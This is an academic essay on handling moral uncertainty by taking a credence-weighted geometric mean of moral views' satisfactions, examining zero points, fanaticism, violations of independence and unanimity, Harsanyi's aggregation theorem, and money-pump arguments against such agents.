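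The random dictator lottery has a different problem: it can give a view less because that view is cautious about risk, and Lloyd sees no reason why it should. Lloyd's example is a donor with credence 0.6 in a view that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. If h per cent of the budget goes to health, the future-focused view's rating is 1 − h/100, and the health view, which is averse to risk, has a rating of √(h/100). The lottery gives the health view an expected rating of 0.6, the same as a guaranteed 36% of the budget. The health view can therefore gain from an agreement that gives it much less than 60%, and with the lottery as the zero, the geometric mean gives it about half. With the zero at each view's worst option, it gets 3/7, or about 43%. If the zero is the proportional split, health gets its full 60%, because any other division would be worse on one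 of the views.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use credences only to set the views' initial shares, and multiply the gains with equal exponents. This changes the answer for the joint charity that scores 70 on both of the donor's views. The proportional split gives the views 60 and 40, so moving everything to the joint charity gains the human view 10 and the animal view 30. Instead of giving the joint charity everything, the equal-exponent product gives about 5% of the budget to the human charity, which offsets some of this difference.

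An agent can use the proportional split only when there is something to divide. In another example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and a rescuer can block either shaft against a flood. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals. The authors therefore give each view a lottery ticket instead of a share of the bricks, which amounts to the random dictator. If the two views are equally likely, the lottery scores 15 on one view and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft saves some of both species and scores 16 and 8, which is better on both views, so the rescuer should leave the shafts alone.

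Doing nothing is a natural zero for a donor, but less so when the views disagree about whether doing nothing is right. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone who could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. She has credence 0.1 in a view that requires pushing him and 0.9 in a view that forbids it. If the zero is doing nothing, pushing is below zero on the view that forbids it, so she must not push. That may be the right answer, but she would get it even with one-in-a-million credence in the prohibition. If the zero is instead each view's worst option, the geometric mean is highest for a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing. The three philosophers disagree with each other about whether randomizing is acceptable here, and they offer a variant in which she takes the likelier option and doesn't push.

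### What happens near zero

A view's marginal weight is the rate at which the logarithm of the score rises with that view's satisfaction, and it equals the view's credence divided by its satisfaction. For a view with credence 0.01, the marginal weight is 0.01 when satisfaction is 1 and ten million when satisfaction is one billionth. But a fall in satisfaction from 1 to one billionth lowers the score by only about 19%, since (10⁻⁹)^0.01 is about 0.81. Each further tenfold fall in satisfaction lowers the score by about 2%.

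If an option is worth exactly zero on one view, its overall score is zero, and any option that leaves every view above zero is better. The view then has a veto, and would have one even at a credence of one in a trillion. Lowering its zero point by a billionth of a unit would replace the veto with a penalty of about 19%. An agent probably could not place a zero point precisely enough to justify so large a difference. The product has no sensible meaning below zero, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt exclude any option that falls below zero on any view.

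A view that is indifferent among all the options causes a similar problem. If its zero point is set at its worst option, every option gives it zero satisfaction, so every option's product is also zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a man who could donate the savings he has put aside for a car. He has some credence in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that he should donate them, and more in a common-sense view on which donating and keeping them are equally acceptable. No option satisfies the common-sense view more than another, so the product gives every option the same score. They conclude that he may donate everything or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view, and they welcome this freedom. If he left the indifferent view out of the product, he would have to donate everything.

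Views on which things can be arbitrarily bad are harder to handle. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that the ratings of the available options have limits, because otherwise a view might have no worst option to serve as its zero. But a very low limit also distorts the result. In the donor's original 60/40 problem, suppose she has another option that rates −M on the animal view and 0 on the human view. If she moves the animal view's zero down to this option, the best amount to give to humans rises from 60 to 60 + 0.6M, up to the full 100, so animals get nothing once M reaches 67. The animal view loses its influence over ordinary decisions because every ordinary option is now far above its zero.

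Setting the zero at doing nothing avoids this but can give a single view a veto. Suppose a view with credence 0.01 rates some catastrophe at −10¹², and an option adds a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it. The risk lowers the option's expected rating on that view by 1,000. Unless the option also does at least that much good on the same view, its rating is below zero and the agent must reject it, whatever the other views favour. Scale invariance doesn't help, because dividing all the view's ratings by a million still leaves the option below zero. The agent could set a minimum for the view's ratings, but that would change how the view ranks risks.

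### Should the choice depend on the stakes?

Much of the appeal of scale invariance is that it limits fanaticism, in which a view with very low credence decides what the agent does because its numbers are so large. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is an even chance that they have already escaped. A utilitarian view with credence 0.99 rates going left at −1 and going right at −2. A view with credence 0.01, based on a duty to save anyone in immediate danger, rates going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000. The weighted sums are about −101 for left and −12 for right, so the robot goes right, even though the view with 99% of the credence rates going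 left higher.

The geometric mean is higher for the left-hand room under a plausible choice of zero. Suppose entering neither room combines both failures, giving ratings of −3 and −11,000, and let this be the zero point. Going left then has satisfactions of 2 and 1,000, and going right has 1 and 10,000. The geometric means are about 2.1 for going left and 1.1 for going right.

Szabo and colleagues prove that the weighted sum is as fanatical as a rule can be under their definition. They assume that the two scales are comparable, but still object to this fanaticism because it lets an agent ignore the views in which it has the most credence. One of their remedies is to choose the option with the highest median rating, weighting each view by its credence. In the example, this follows the utilitarian view. But finding a median means ranking different views' ratings against each other, so it still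 requires a common scale.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also count resistance to fanaticism as a merit, though they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory of choice that avoids fanaticism must be timid, meaning that it sometimes turns down an arbitrarily large increase in the value of a good outcome to avoid a tiny reduction in the outcome's probability.

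They also show that the geometric mean can be fanatical. Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 in a common-sense view and 0.01 in an unusual one, and the common-sense view's top option gives the unusual view zero satisfaction. The geometric mean chooses the unusual view's top option whenever this lowers the common-sense view's satisfaction by less than about 1%. If the common-sense view's zero point is set low enough, even a serious loss will be less than 1%. The rule's resistance to fanaticism therefore depends on where the zero points are.

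The case against scale invariance is that moral views can really differ in how much is at stake. Lloyd considers an objection to his own theory, which is also scale invariant. Suppose an agent moves her credence from one view to another that ranks everything the same way but on which every difference matters a hundred times as much. She now thinks far more may be at stake, yet under scale-invariant rules she should act exactly as before.

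Lloyd replies that stakes on different moral views cannot be compared. His opponents, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, point to two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. Both treat human welfare the same way, so it seems obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd thinks one could just as well say that it matters more on the version that counts only humans, because nothing else matters on that version. He also argues that no exchange rate works between a view that values total happiness and one that values average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, then quadrupling a population of 6 billion while halving average happiness matters 12 billion times more on the total view than on the average view. A rate chosen to fix this gives equally strange results in other cases.

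The argument about total and average happiness is persuasive, but it doesn't show that all comparisons fail. If some succeed, the donor who divides her money 90/10 between humans and insects is ignoring something that should affect her choice.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish between saying that a decision matters more on one view than on another in absolute terms, which requires an exchange rate, and saying that it matters more than most decisions do on the same view, which does not. The geometric mean can take the second kind of comparison into account. Their example is a person who has credence 0.6 in a view on which eating meat is fine and 0.4 in a view on which it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. If her only options are meat and vegetables, and each view's zero is set at the worse option, the geometric mean recommends a 60% chance of eating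 meat, however slight her preference is.

Suppose she instead sets each view's zero at the worst thing she could do on an ordinary day. On the permissive view, meat might rate 100 and vegetables 99. On the other view, meat might rate 1 and vegetables 100. The geometric means are about 16 for meat and 99 for vegetables, so she should eat vegetables. This result depends on how dinner compares with other possible actions on each view's own scale, and multiplying either scale by a constant would not change her choice. Considering several decisions together can have a similar effect, because she can go against each view on the decisions that matter least according to that view.

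Side payments can also make a rule respond to stakes when those stakes are comparable across people. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing tokens that are worth more to Bob. They can agree that Bob takes all the tokens and Alice gets a fair share of the money. Trades between moral views can only use the agent's own resources. One view could get more of a donor's money in exchange for less of her time, but this trade isn't possible when she has only money to give, as in the insect example.

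A weighted sum can also work without given exchange rates if the agent first rescales each view's ratings to have the same range, or the same variance, across the available options. This version is scale invariant too. With equal ranges, the donor in the insect example gives everything to humans and Jane gives everything to deworming. Like the geometric mean with a worst-option zero, this sum can change its recommendation when someone adds a terrible option, and the same remedy works. In the published 2024 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it an open question whether the bargaining approach or a weighted sum of this kind is better.

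## Where does the geometric mean violate independence, and could another rule avoid it?

Kelly's gambler and the donor both maximize a weighted sum of logarithms, but only the gambler satisfies independence. They differ when they can leave a decision to a random device. Suppose the gambler can either divide his capital 60/40 between heads and tails or use a device that puts everything on heads with probability 0.6 and everything on tails with probability 0.4. He would much rather divide his capital, because the device would leave him broke 48% of the time and the logarithm falls without limit as capital approaches zero. The donor is indifferent between dividing her money and using such a device.

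The gambler takes the logarithm of the capital he ends up with, after chance has settled everything. The donor first averages each view's satisfaction over chance and then takes the logarithm of the average. Consider an option that leads to outcome s with probability q and otherwise to outcome t. The gambler's method, applied to two moral views, gives it the score

q × [p₁ log u₁(s) + p₂ log u₂(s)] + (1 − q) × [p₁ log u₁(t) + p₂ log u₂(t)].

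The donor's score is

p₁ log [q u₁(s) + (1 − q) u₁(t)] + p₂ log [q u₂(s) + (1 − q) u₂(t)].

The gambler's formula gives each outcome a fixed number and averages these numbers by probability. Every rule of this form satisfies independence if the numbers are finite, because mixing the same third lottery into two options adds the same amount to both scores. If ruin is possible, every lottery that includes it scores minus infinity, so the gambler can't rank such lotteries against each other. In the donor's formula, both outcomes are inside the same logarithm, so the contribution of one depends on the other. The violation comes from averaging over chance before multiplying the views' satisfactions. When q is 1, the two formulas agree, so multiplying causes no violation while every option is free of chance.

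The pseudonymous LessWrong author StrivingForLegibility (2024) reaches the same diagnosis in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, but starts with a rule that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent who ranks lotteries by a geometric average over chance satisfies them because taking logarithms turns her rule into expected utility. She still satisfies them if she then takes a geometric average over views, because the two steps are equivalent to one geometric average over every pair of view and outcome, weighted by credence times probability. The donor's rule can't be reduced in this way, because it takes an ordinary average over chance before taking a geometric average over views.

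### A coin toss that beats both of its outcomes

Suppose an agent has equal credence in two views. Option A gives them satisfactions of 0.9 and 0.1, and option B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each option scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If she tosses a fair coin between A and B, each view's expected satisfaction is 0.5, so the toss scores 0.5. Independence, together with the other axioms, requires her to be indifferent among all three. A and B are equally good, so replacing B with A in the toss should make no difference, and a toss between A and A is just A.

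The violation doesn't depend on a tie. If the second view's satisfaction with B is 0.88 instead of 0.9, B scores about 0.297 and the agent prefers A. Independence then requires her to prefer A to an even chance of A or B. But the even chance gives the views satisfactions of 0.5 and 0.49 and scores about 0.495, so she prefers it to A.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the violation in the same way. Independence concerns preferences between lotteries, but their rule only picks the best option from a set. They therefore count one option as at least as good as another if the agent may choose it when only those two are available. In their example, a donor can give everything to poverty relief or everything to animal welfare. If the two are equally good, independence implies that any lottery between them is exactly as good as either one. But a lottery can have a higher product than both, which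 contradicts this. They conclude that no weighted sum, whatever its exchange rates, always picks the same options as the product.

Their proof requires each view's zero point to stay the same across pairs of options. If the agent instead set each view's zero at the worse option in each pair, then whenever two views disagreed about a pair, each option would score zero on one view, so the two would tie. She would prefer one option to another only when both views ranked it higher, and such preferences satisfy independence. But transitivity would fail, because A would tie with B, and B would tie with an option worth 0.8 and 0.05, even though both views rank A above that option.

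A third option can also reverse the donor's preference between two others. Suppose a court has an even chance of ordering her to give all 100 to humans, and she must file instructions now in case she wins. Without the court case, she prefers giving 60 to humans and 40 to animals, which scores 51.0, to giving 20 to humans and 80 to animals, which scores 34.8. With the case pending, the 60/40 instruction gives the views expected satisfactions of 80 and 20, for a score of 45.9. The 20/80 instruction gives them 60 and 40, for a score of 51.0, so she now prefers it.

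Like the restaurant booking, her instructions matter in only one of the two cases. But the 50% chance that humans get everything already raises the human view's expected satisfaction, so the geometric mean gives less weight to further gains for that view.

### Taking the average over chance last

An agent can keep the geometric mean and still satisfy independence by reversing the order of the donor's two steps. The donor's rule, called the ex ante rule, takes each view's expected satisfaction and then the geometric mean of these expectations. The ex post rule takes the geometric mean of the views' satisfactions in each possible outcome and then averages these means by probability. The two rules rank options identically when no chance is involved.

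Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the ex ante rule with the weighted sum in an example that also shows how the ex ante rule differs from the ex post rule. Two views have equal credence, and two states of the world are equally likely. Act a gives the views satisfactions of 2 and 1 in one state and 1 and 2 in the other. Act b gives them 2 and 1 in both states.

| Rule | Act a | Act b |
|---|---|---|
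| Weighted sum | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ex ante geometric mean | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| Ex post geometric mean | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The ex ante rule prefers act a because each view expects 1.5 from it, whereas the views expect 2 and 1 from act b. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe act a as morally safe, since its expected value is the same whichever view is correct. Under the ex post rule the acts tie, because every possible outcome leaves one view at 2 and the other at 1. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the Nash products as about 0.58 and 0.5. These figures appear to be the base-2 logarithms of 1.5 and 1.41, and the ranking is the same.)

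They object that the ex ante rule makes the donor indifferent between dividing her money and gambling with it. The ex post rule also avoids this problem. Every outcome of the random device leaves one view with nothing, so under the ex post rule the device scores 0 and the 60/40 split scores 51.0.

The ex post rule satisfies independence but can violate unanimity. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two views and must choose between a sure option and a coin toss. The sure option gives each view a satisfaction of 1. The coin toss gives the first view 2.5 and the second 0.1 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each view's expected satisfaction from the coin toss is 1.3. But the geometric mean of either outcome is √(2.5 × 0.1) = 0.5, so the ex post rule scores the coin toss at 0.5 and the sure option at 1. The agent picks the sure option, although the coin toss has higher expected satisfaction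 for every view in which she has any credence. The ex ante rule scores the coin toss at 1.3 and picks it.

The loss can be very large. Under the ex post rule, the donor would rather burn 99 of her 100 dollars and divide the last one 60/40 than let the device allocate the full amount. Yet both views expect 100 times as much from the device, which gives the human view an expected 60 instead of 0.6 and the animal view 40 instead of 0.4. In a society, one could defend a similar choice as preventing inequality between people who all have to live with the result. This defence is weaker for moral views, because at most one of two conflicting views is correct, and the donor is sure that the correct view, whichever it is, favours the device.

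Economists and philosophers have studied the same choice of order for prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) compares three ways to extend it to lotteries. The first applies a concave function (one that rises ever more slowly) to each person's expected well-being and adds the results. If the function is a logarithm and moral views weighted by credence replace people, this becomes the ex ante geometric mean. The second finds, for each outcome, the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, and takes the expected value of that level. With the same substitutions, the level is the geometric mean, so this is the ex post rule. The third takes the expected value of the sum of the transformed well-being levels. Its counterpart for moral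 views is an expected-logarithm rule, the gambler's method from the start of this section.

The expected-logarithm rule and the ex post rule both satisfy independence and violate unanimity, but they treat small risks very differently. If a 60/40 split carries a one-in-a-million chance of sending everything to humans by mistake, the ex post rule lowers the split's score by one part in a million. The expected-logarithm rule lowers it to minus infinity, because the animal view might end up with zero.

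They also differ when a decision affects only one view's satisfaction. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the animal view's satisfaction will be 100 in the first and 1 in the second, whatever the agent does. The human view's satisfaction is 4 and 1 under a programme, and 1 and 9 under an alternative. At equal credence, the ex post rule scores the programme at (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5 and the alternative at (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. It picks the programme, even though the human view's expected satisfaction is 5 under the alternative and only 2.5 under the programme. If the animal view's satisfaction were 1 in both states, the scores would be 1.5 and 2, and the rule would pick the alternative. The expected-logarithm rule picks the alternative in both cases, because the animal view's logarithms add the same amount to both options' scores.

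### Why no other rule escapes

The conflict between independence and unanimity affects many rules besides the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a choice between two options for two people. Either a coin toss decides which of them gets a well-being level of 80 and which gets 20, or both get slightly less than 50 for certain. If we replace the people with two views of equal credence and set the sure level at 49, the geometric mean is 49 for the sure option and 40 for each outcome of the coin toss.

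If a rule, like the product, ranks the sure option above each of the two unequal outcomes, independence implies that replacing (80, 20) in the coin toss with the sure option is an improvement. Replacing (20, 80) as well is a further improvement and leaves only the sure option, so the rule must rank the sure option above the coin toss. But unanimity requires the opposite, because on each view the expected value of the coin toss is 50 and that of the sure option is 49. The argument assumes transitivity but not completeness or continuity, so dropping either of those does not resolve the conflict. The weighted sum avoids the conflict because it rates each unequal outcome at 50, above the sure option.

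Harsanyi published the general result in 1955, for individuals and the society they belong to. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses a precise version by the economist John Weymark. In terms of moral views, suppose that each view ranks lotteries by the expected value of its rating uᵢ, and that the agent also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function U. Then:

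- If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every view is, U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c for some constants. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on may be negative.
- If she also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every view does, the weights can all be zero or above.
- If, in addition, she prefers a lottery whenever every view ranks it at least as high and some view ranks it higher, the weights can all be positive.
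- If for each view there are two lotteries that it ranks differently while every other view is indifferent between them, the weights are unique up to multiplication by a common factor.

The theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every view is, whereas unanimity covers only cases in which every view expects more from one option. With continuity, unanimity implies this assumption if all the views agree in strictly preferring one lottery to another in at least one case, such as using the money well over burning it. Suppose every view is indifferent between L and M. If we mix a tiny chance of using the money well into L, and the same chance of burning it into M, every view prefers the first mixture, so the agent must too, however tiny the chance. By continuity, she cannot strictly prefer M to L. The same argument with L and M exchanged shows that she cannot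 strictly prefer L to M, so she is indifferent.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof in which two people named Ann and Bob receive pieces of fruit. A version for two moral views starts with an outcome that both rate at 0, and sets the agent's utility for it, V(0, 0), to 0. To find her utility for an outcome that the views rate at a and b, compare a fair coin toss between (a, b) and (0, 0) with a fair coin toss between (a, 0) and (0, b). One view expects a/2 from both coin tosses, and the other expects b/2 from both. By unanimity, the agent is indifferent between them. Since her utility for a lottery is its expected utility,

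½V(a, b) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b),

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

Now suppose a is between 0 and 1. Both views are indifferent between (a, 0) and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and otherwise (0, 0). The agent must be indifferent too, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to b, and the result is

V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1),

which is a weighted sum.

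The two coin tosses also show how each version of the geometric mean avoids this conclusion. Suppose a and b are both 1 and the credences are equal. The ex ante rule scores both tosses at 0.5, as unanimity requires, but the second toss's outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each score 0, so the toss's score is not the average of its outcomes' scores. The ex post rule does average the outcomes' scores, which gives 0.5 for the first toss and 0 for the second, so the agent prefers the first even though both views are indifferent between them.

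This proof assumes that an outcome exists for every combination of ratings. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption, which he made explicit only in 1992. Moral views may not satisfy this assumption, because they agree about many things, and there may be no outcome that one view rates as excellent and another as terrible. The theorem still holds without it. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985), for example, proves the theorem with a separating hyperplane, a standard tool of geometry, though the weights may then not be unique.

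The theorem doesn't show that the weights are the agent's credences, since each weight could be a credence multiplied by any exchange rate. However, the weights must be the same in every choice. The geometric mean's choice also has the highest weighted sum at certain exchange rates, but those rates change with the available options. If the donor can give only to the two specialized charities, the rates come from dividing one view's ratings by 60 and the other's by 40. Once the joint charity is available, they come from dividing both views' ratings by 70.

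An agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences cannot satisfy both independence and unanimity unless its rule is a weighted sum. The ex ante geometric mean violates independence, and the ex post rule violates unanimity. Allowing incomplete preferences does not clearly help. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study people who each have a set of utility functions and sometimes reserve judgment. They propose a unanimity principle that applies even when some people are undecided, and prove that society's utility functions are still weighted sums of individual ones.

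The expected-logarithm rule would satisfy both independence and unanimity if the views themselves treated risk differently, each ranking lotteries by the expected logarithm of its satisfaction. Both views would then reject the coin toss between (2.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 2.5), because its expected logarithm is log 0.5 for each, compared with log 1 for the sure option. But the logarithm of satisfaction would now be the scale on which each view maximizes expected value, so the rule would be a weighted sum on that scale.

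### When the views disagree about the facts

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes that Harsanyi's theorem applies only when probabilities are objective or agreed. A donor who uses her own probabilities for every view meets this condition. But some moral views, including many religious ones, come with factual beliefs, and she might want to use each view's own beliefs when judging lotteries by that view.

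Suppose two views have equal credence, and an event has probability 0.9 on the first view and 0.1 on the second. An option scores 1 on the first view and 0 on the second if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't. By each view's own probabilities, the option's expected score is 0.9, so both views rank it above a sure 0.8 on each. But the weighted sum is 0.5 for the option and 0.8 for the sure alternative whether or not the event happens, so the agent's own probability for the event makes no difference. Even the weighted sum therefore violates unanimity when the views disagree about probabilities. The agent could restore unanimity by taking the weighted sum of the views' own expected scores, which is 0.9 for the option, but she would then choose an option that scores less than the alternative in every outcome. The ex ante geometric mean has the same defect when the views agree on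 probabilities, as the coin toss between (80, 20) and (20, 80) showed.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows how little disagreement is needed. Earlier economists proved that if people maximize expected utility but hold different beliefs, respecting unanimity makes one of them a dictator. Nakamura allows vaguer beliefs. Each person assigns every probability distribution a number c, 0 for the distributions she finds most plausible and higher for others. She ranks option f at least as high as option g if, under every distribution, the expected utility of f plus c is at least the expected utility of g. Such preferences can be incomplete and can violate transitivity and independence.

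Suppose the planner has preferences of this kind too, and that for every person some pair of outcomes matters to that person alone. If the planner respects unanimity, her utility function is again a weighted sum, and every distribution she finds most plausible must also be among the most plausible for each person with a positive weight. If no distribution is most plausible for everyone, she has to give someone a weight of zero. For example, if the single most plausible probability that insects are sentient is 1% on one view and 1.1% on another, she must ignore one of the two. Nakamura also cites a 2016 paper in which Stéphane Zuber concluded that a much weaker independence condition does not remove the difficulty.

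This is a serious problem for a government that wants to respect its citizens' beliefs, but a less serious one for a single agent. She can hold her own beliefs about insects while giving credence to a moral theory whose defenders believe something else. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the views agree on the option only because they disagree about the event, so their agreement gives her little reason to follow them.

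### Treating moral uncertainty differently from chance

The ex ante rule is neutral about risk within each view but averse to uncertainty about which view is correct. Anyone defending it has to explain why the two should be treated differently. A similar question arises in another of Harsanyi's arguments for utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues distinguish the observer's imaginary lottery over who she will be from the real lotteries that people face. If she keeps the two separate, axioms like Harsanyi's lead to generalized utilitarianism, which adds up a transformation of each person's expected utility. The ex ante geometric mean has this form, with moral views in place of people and the logarithm as the transformation.

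If the observer must instead be indifferent between the two kinds of lottery, Grant and colleagues obtain Harsanyi's utilitarian sum again. For the donor, the corresponding requirement is that a 0.4 credence in the animal view counts the same as a 0.4 chance in a lottery. A companion paper examines rules that take the average over chance last. Under certain assumptions about the range of available outcomes, Grant and colleagues find that only utilitarian rules belong to both families, so the sum is the only possible compromise between the ex ante and ex post approaches.

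A well-known model in economics has the same structure as the ex ante rule. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, consider a person who does not know which of several probability distributions is the right one. She has beliefs μ about the distributions, and for each distribution π she works out the expected utility of an act f. She then applies an increasing function φ to each result and averages by her beliefs, which gives the act a value of

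E_μ φ(E_π u(f)).

This becomes the logarithm of the ex ante geometric mean if we replace μ with credences and E_π u(f) with each view's expected satisfaction, and let φ be the logarithm.

The coin example has an exact parallel in bets on an urn. The urn contains either 90% red balls and 10% black balls or the reverse, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A bet is worth 1 if the person names the colour of the ball drawn and 0 otherwise. Betting on red has an expected value of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, and these values are swapped for black. If φ is the logarithm, she values each bet the same as a sure 0.3. If she tosses a coin to decide which colour to name, her expected value is 0.5 under both hypotheses, so she values the coin toss the same as a sure 0.5.

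The basis for choosing φ differs between the two cases because the urn hypotheses disagree about probabilities but share one utility scale, while moral views disagree about values and, in the donor's case, share one set of probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues use φ to represent a person's attitude to ambiguity separately from her beliefs, so two people with the same beliefs can have different functions. As aversion to ambiguity increases without limit, their model approaches a rule that considers only the worst expected utility. An agent without exchange rates between her moral views can't choose φ to suit her attitude, because with any φ other than the logarithm her choices would depend on the units of each view's scale.

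Another difference is that someone who draws enough balls from the urn will learn which hypothesis is correct, but the donor's gifts never reveal which moral view is correct. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth model a later axiomatic foundation and study the special case in which the person believes that data could reveal the true distribution. The parallel with the smooth model means that the donor's violation of independence belongs to a family of preferences economists already study, but it doesn't show that those preferences are reasonable.

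The following table compares the rules, assuming positive satisfactions, agreed probabilities, and fixed exchange rates and zero points. State dominance, a condition from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires an option to rank higher than another if its outcome is better in every state. The column on unaffected views shows whether the choice stays the same when the only change is to the satisfaction of a view that the decision can't affect.

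| Rule | Independence | Unanimity | State dominance | Ignores unaffected views | Needs no exchange rates | Splits a linear budget by credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ex ante geometric mean | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex post geometric mean | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected logarithm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

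## Can an agent that maximizes the geometric mean be exploited?

An agent could violate independence and never be worse off for it. To show that the violation is irrational, philosophers look for a situation in which it makes the agent worse off. The best-known kind is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) uses in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend the axioms of expected utility theory.

His opening example, which goes back to the 1950s, is a professor with circular preferences. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes she has her first contract back and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

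If the professor knows what the dean is planning, she can accept the first change and refuse the second. A convincing money pump has to work on an agent who knows about every offer in advance, and lead her to pay for something she knew she could have for free.

How the agent uses this knowledge depends on how she plans. A naive agent compares the complete plans open to her, picks the best and takes its first step, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent works backward. She predicts what she would choose at each later point and takes those predictions as given when she chooses now. A resolute agent picks the best plan and follows it, even at points where she would choose differently if she had not adopted it. Naive and sophisticated agents both choose anew at each point, because they ignore branches that chance has already ruled out.

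### Paying to seal an instruction

The donor with a court case pending is vulnerable to this kind of money pump. While there is an even chance that the court will send everything to humans, she prefers the 20/80 instruction, which scores 51.0, to the 60/40 instruction, which scores 45.9. But if she wins the case, she will prefer 60/40.

Suppose she can revise her instruction for free after the ruling, and her lawyer offers to make the 20/80 instruction irrevocable now for 5 dollars. A sophisticated donor predicts that if she refuses and then wins, she will switch to 60/40, so refusing gives a score of 45.9. Paying leaves her with 95 dollars, expected values of 57 and 38 for the two views, and a score of 48.5, so she pays. But she could have filed the 20/80 instruction and left it alone, which would have given expected values of 60 and 40. Whichever way the court rules, she divides the money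 as she would have under that free plan, but has 5% less to give. She would have paid almost 10 dollars if the lawyer had asked for it.

A naive donor turns the lawyer down because she expects not to revise the 20/80 instruction. If she wins, though, she wants to change it to 60/40. If the court charges 5 dollars for revisions, she will pay, because a 60/40 split of the remaining 95 dollars scores 48.5, while a 20/80 split of 100 dollars scores 34.8. She could have filed the 60/40 instruction at the start for free. A resolute donor files the 20/80 instruction and keeps to it, so she pays neither the lawyer nor the court.

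The lawyer's offer follows Gustafsson's money pump for independence, in which the agent pays first to avoid a dispute about backward reasoning. Predicting one's later choices often means assuming that one will choose rationally even after a mistake, and it is not obvious why one should assume this. The donor doesn't need the assumption. If refusing the lawyer were rational, she could reach the later choice without having made a mistake. She would then revise her instruction and end up worse off than if she had paid, so refusing is irrational. If she pays, she has nothing more to decide.

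Gustafsson relies on several principles to conclude from such a case that the preferences themselves are irrational. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Another is that an agent who prefers one option to another will always accept some small fee to get the one she prefers. He also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, however unlikely.

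The most disputed principle is decision-tree separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. If the donor accepts it, then after winning her case she ignores the fact that she might have lost, although that possibility was her reason for preferring the 20/80 instruction.

### Paying for another toss

The fair coin toss between options A (0.9, 0.1) and B (0.1, 0.9) gives an exploiter a different opportunity. The toss scores 0.5, although either option alone scores 0.3. Suppose the agent, who has equal credence in the two views, tosses the coin and gets A. Reopening the decision would lower the value by 0.05 according to each view, perhaps because she would have to cancel some arrangements.

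If she chooses node by node, she prefers a new toss, with an expected value of 0.45 on each view, to A, which scores 0.3, so she pays for the toss. The result is worth 0.85 on one view and 0.05 on the other, for a score of about 0.21. A third toss at the same price scores 0.4, so she pays again, and the result is worth 0.8 on one view and 0 on the other.

Before the first toss, the expected value on each view is 0.5 if the agent will accept the result, but only 0.4 if she will pay for two more tosses. Paying leaves her with the same even gamble between A and B, minus 0.1 on both views whichever option the coin picks. But at the time of each payment, tossing again is worse on one view and better on the other. If the coin has just picked A, for example, tossing again lowers the expected value from 0.9 to 0.45 on the first view and raises it from 0.1 to 0.45 on the second. The payments are worse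 on both views only when evaluated before the first toss.

If tosses were free, she would lose only time, though possibly a lot of it. A new toss always scores higher than the result of the last one, so without a deadline she would never act on any result.

The losses can be large if each extra toss reduces both views' satisfactions by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. The agent will accept any reduction below 40%, since 60% of 0.5 is 0.3. The ratio between the two satisfactions is still nine to one after each toss, so she will accept the same reduction again. Five extra tosses at 39% each lower each view's expected satisfaction, calculated before the first toss, from 0.5 to about 0.04.

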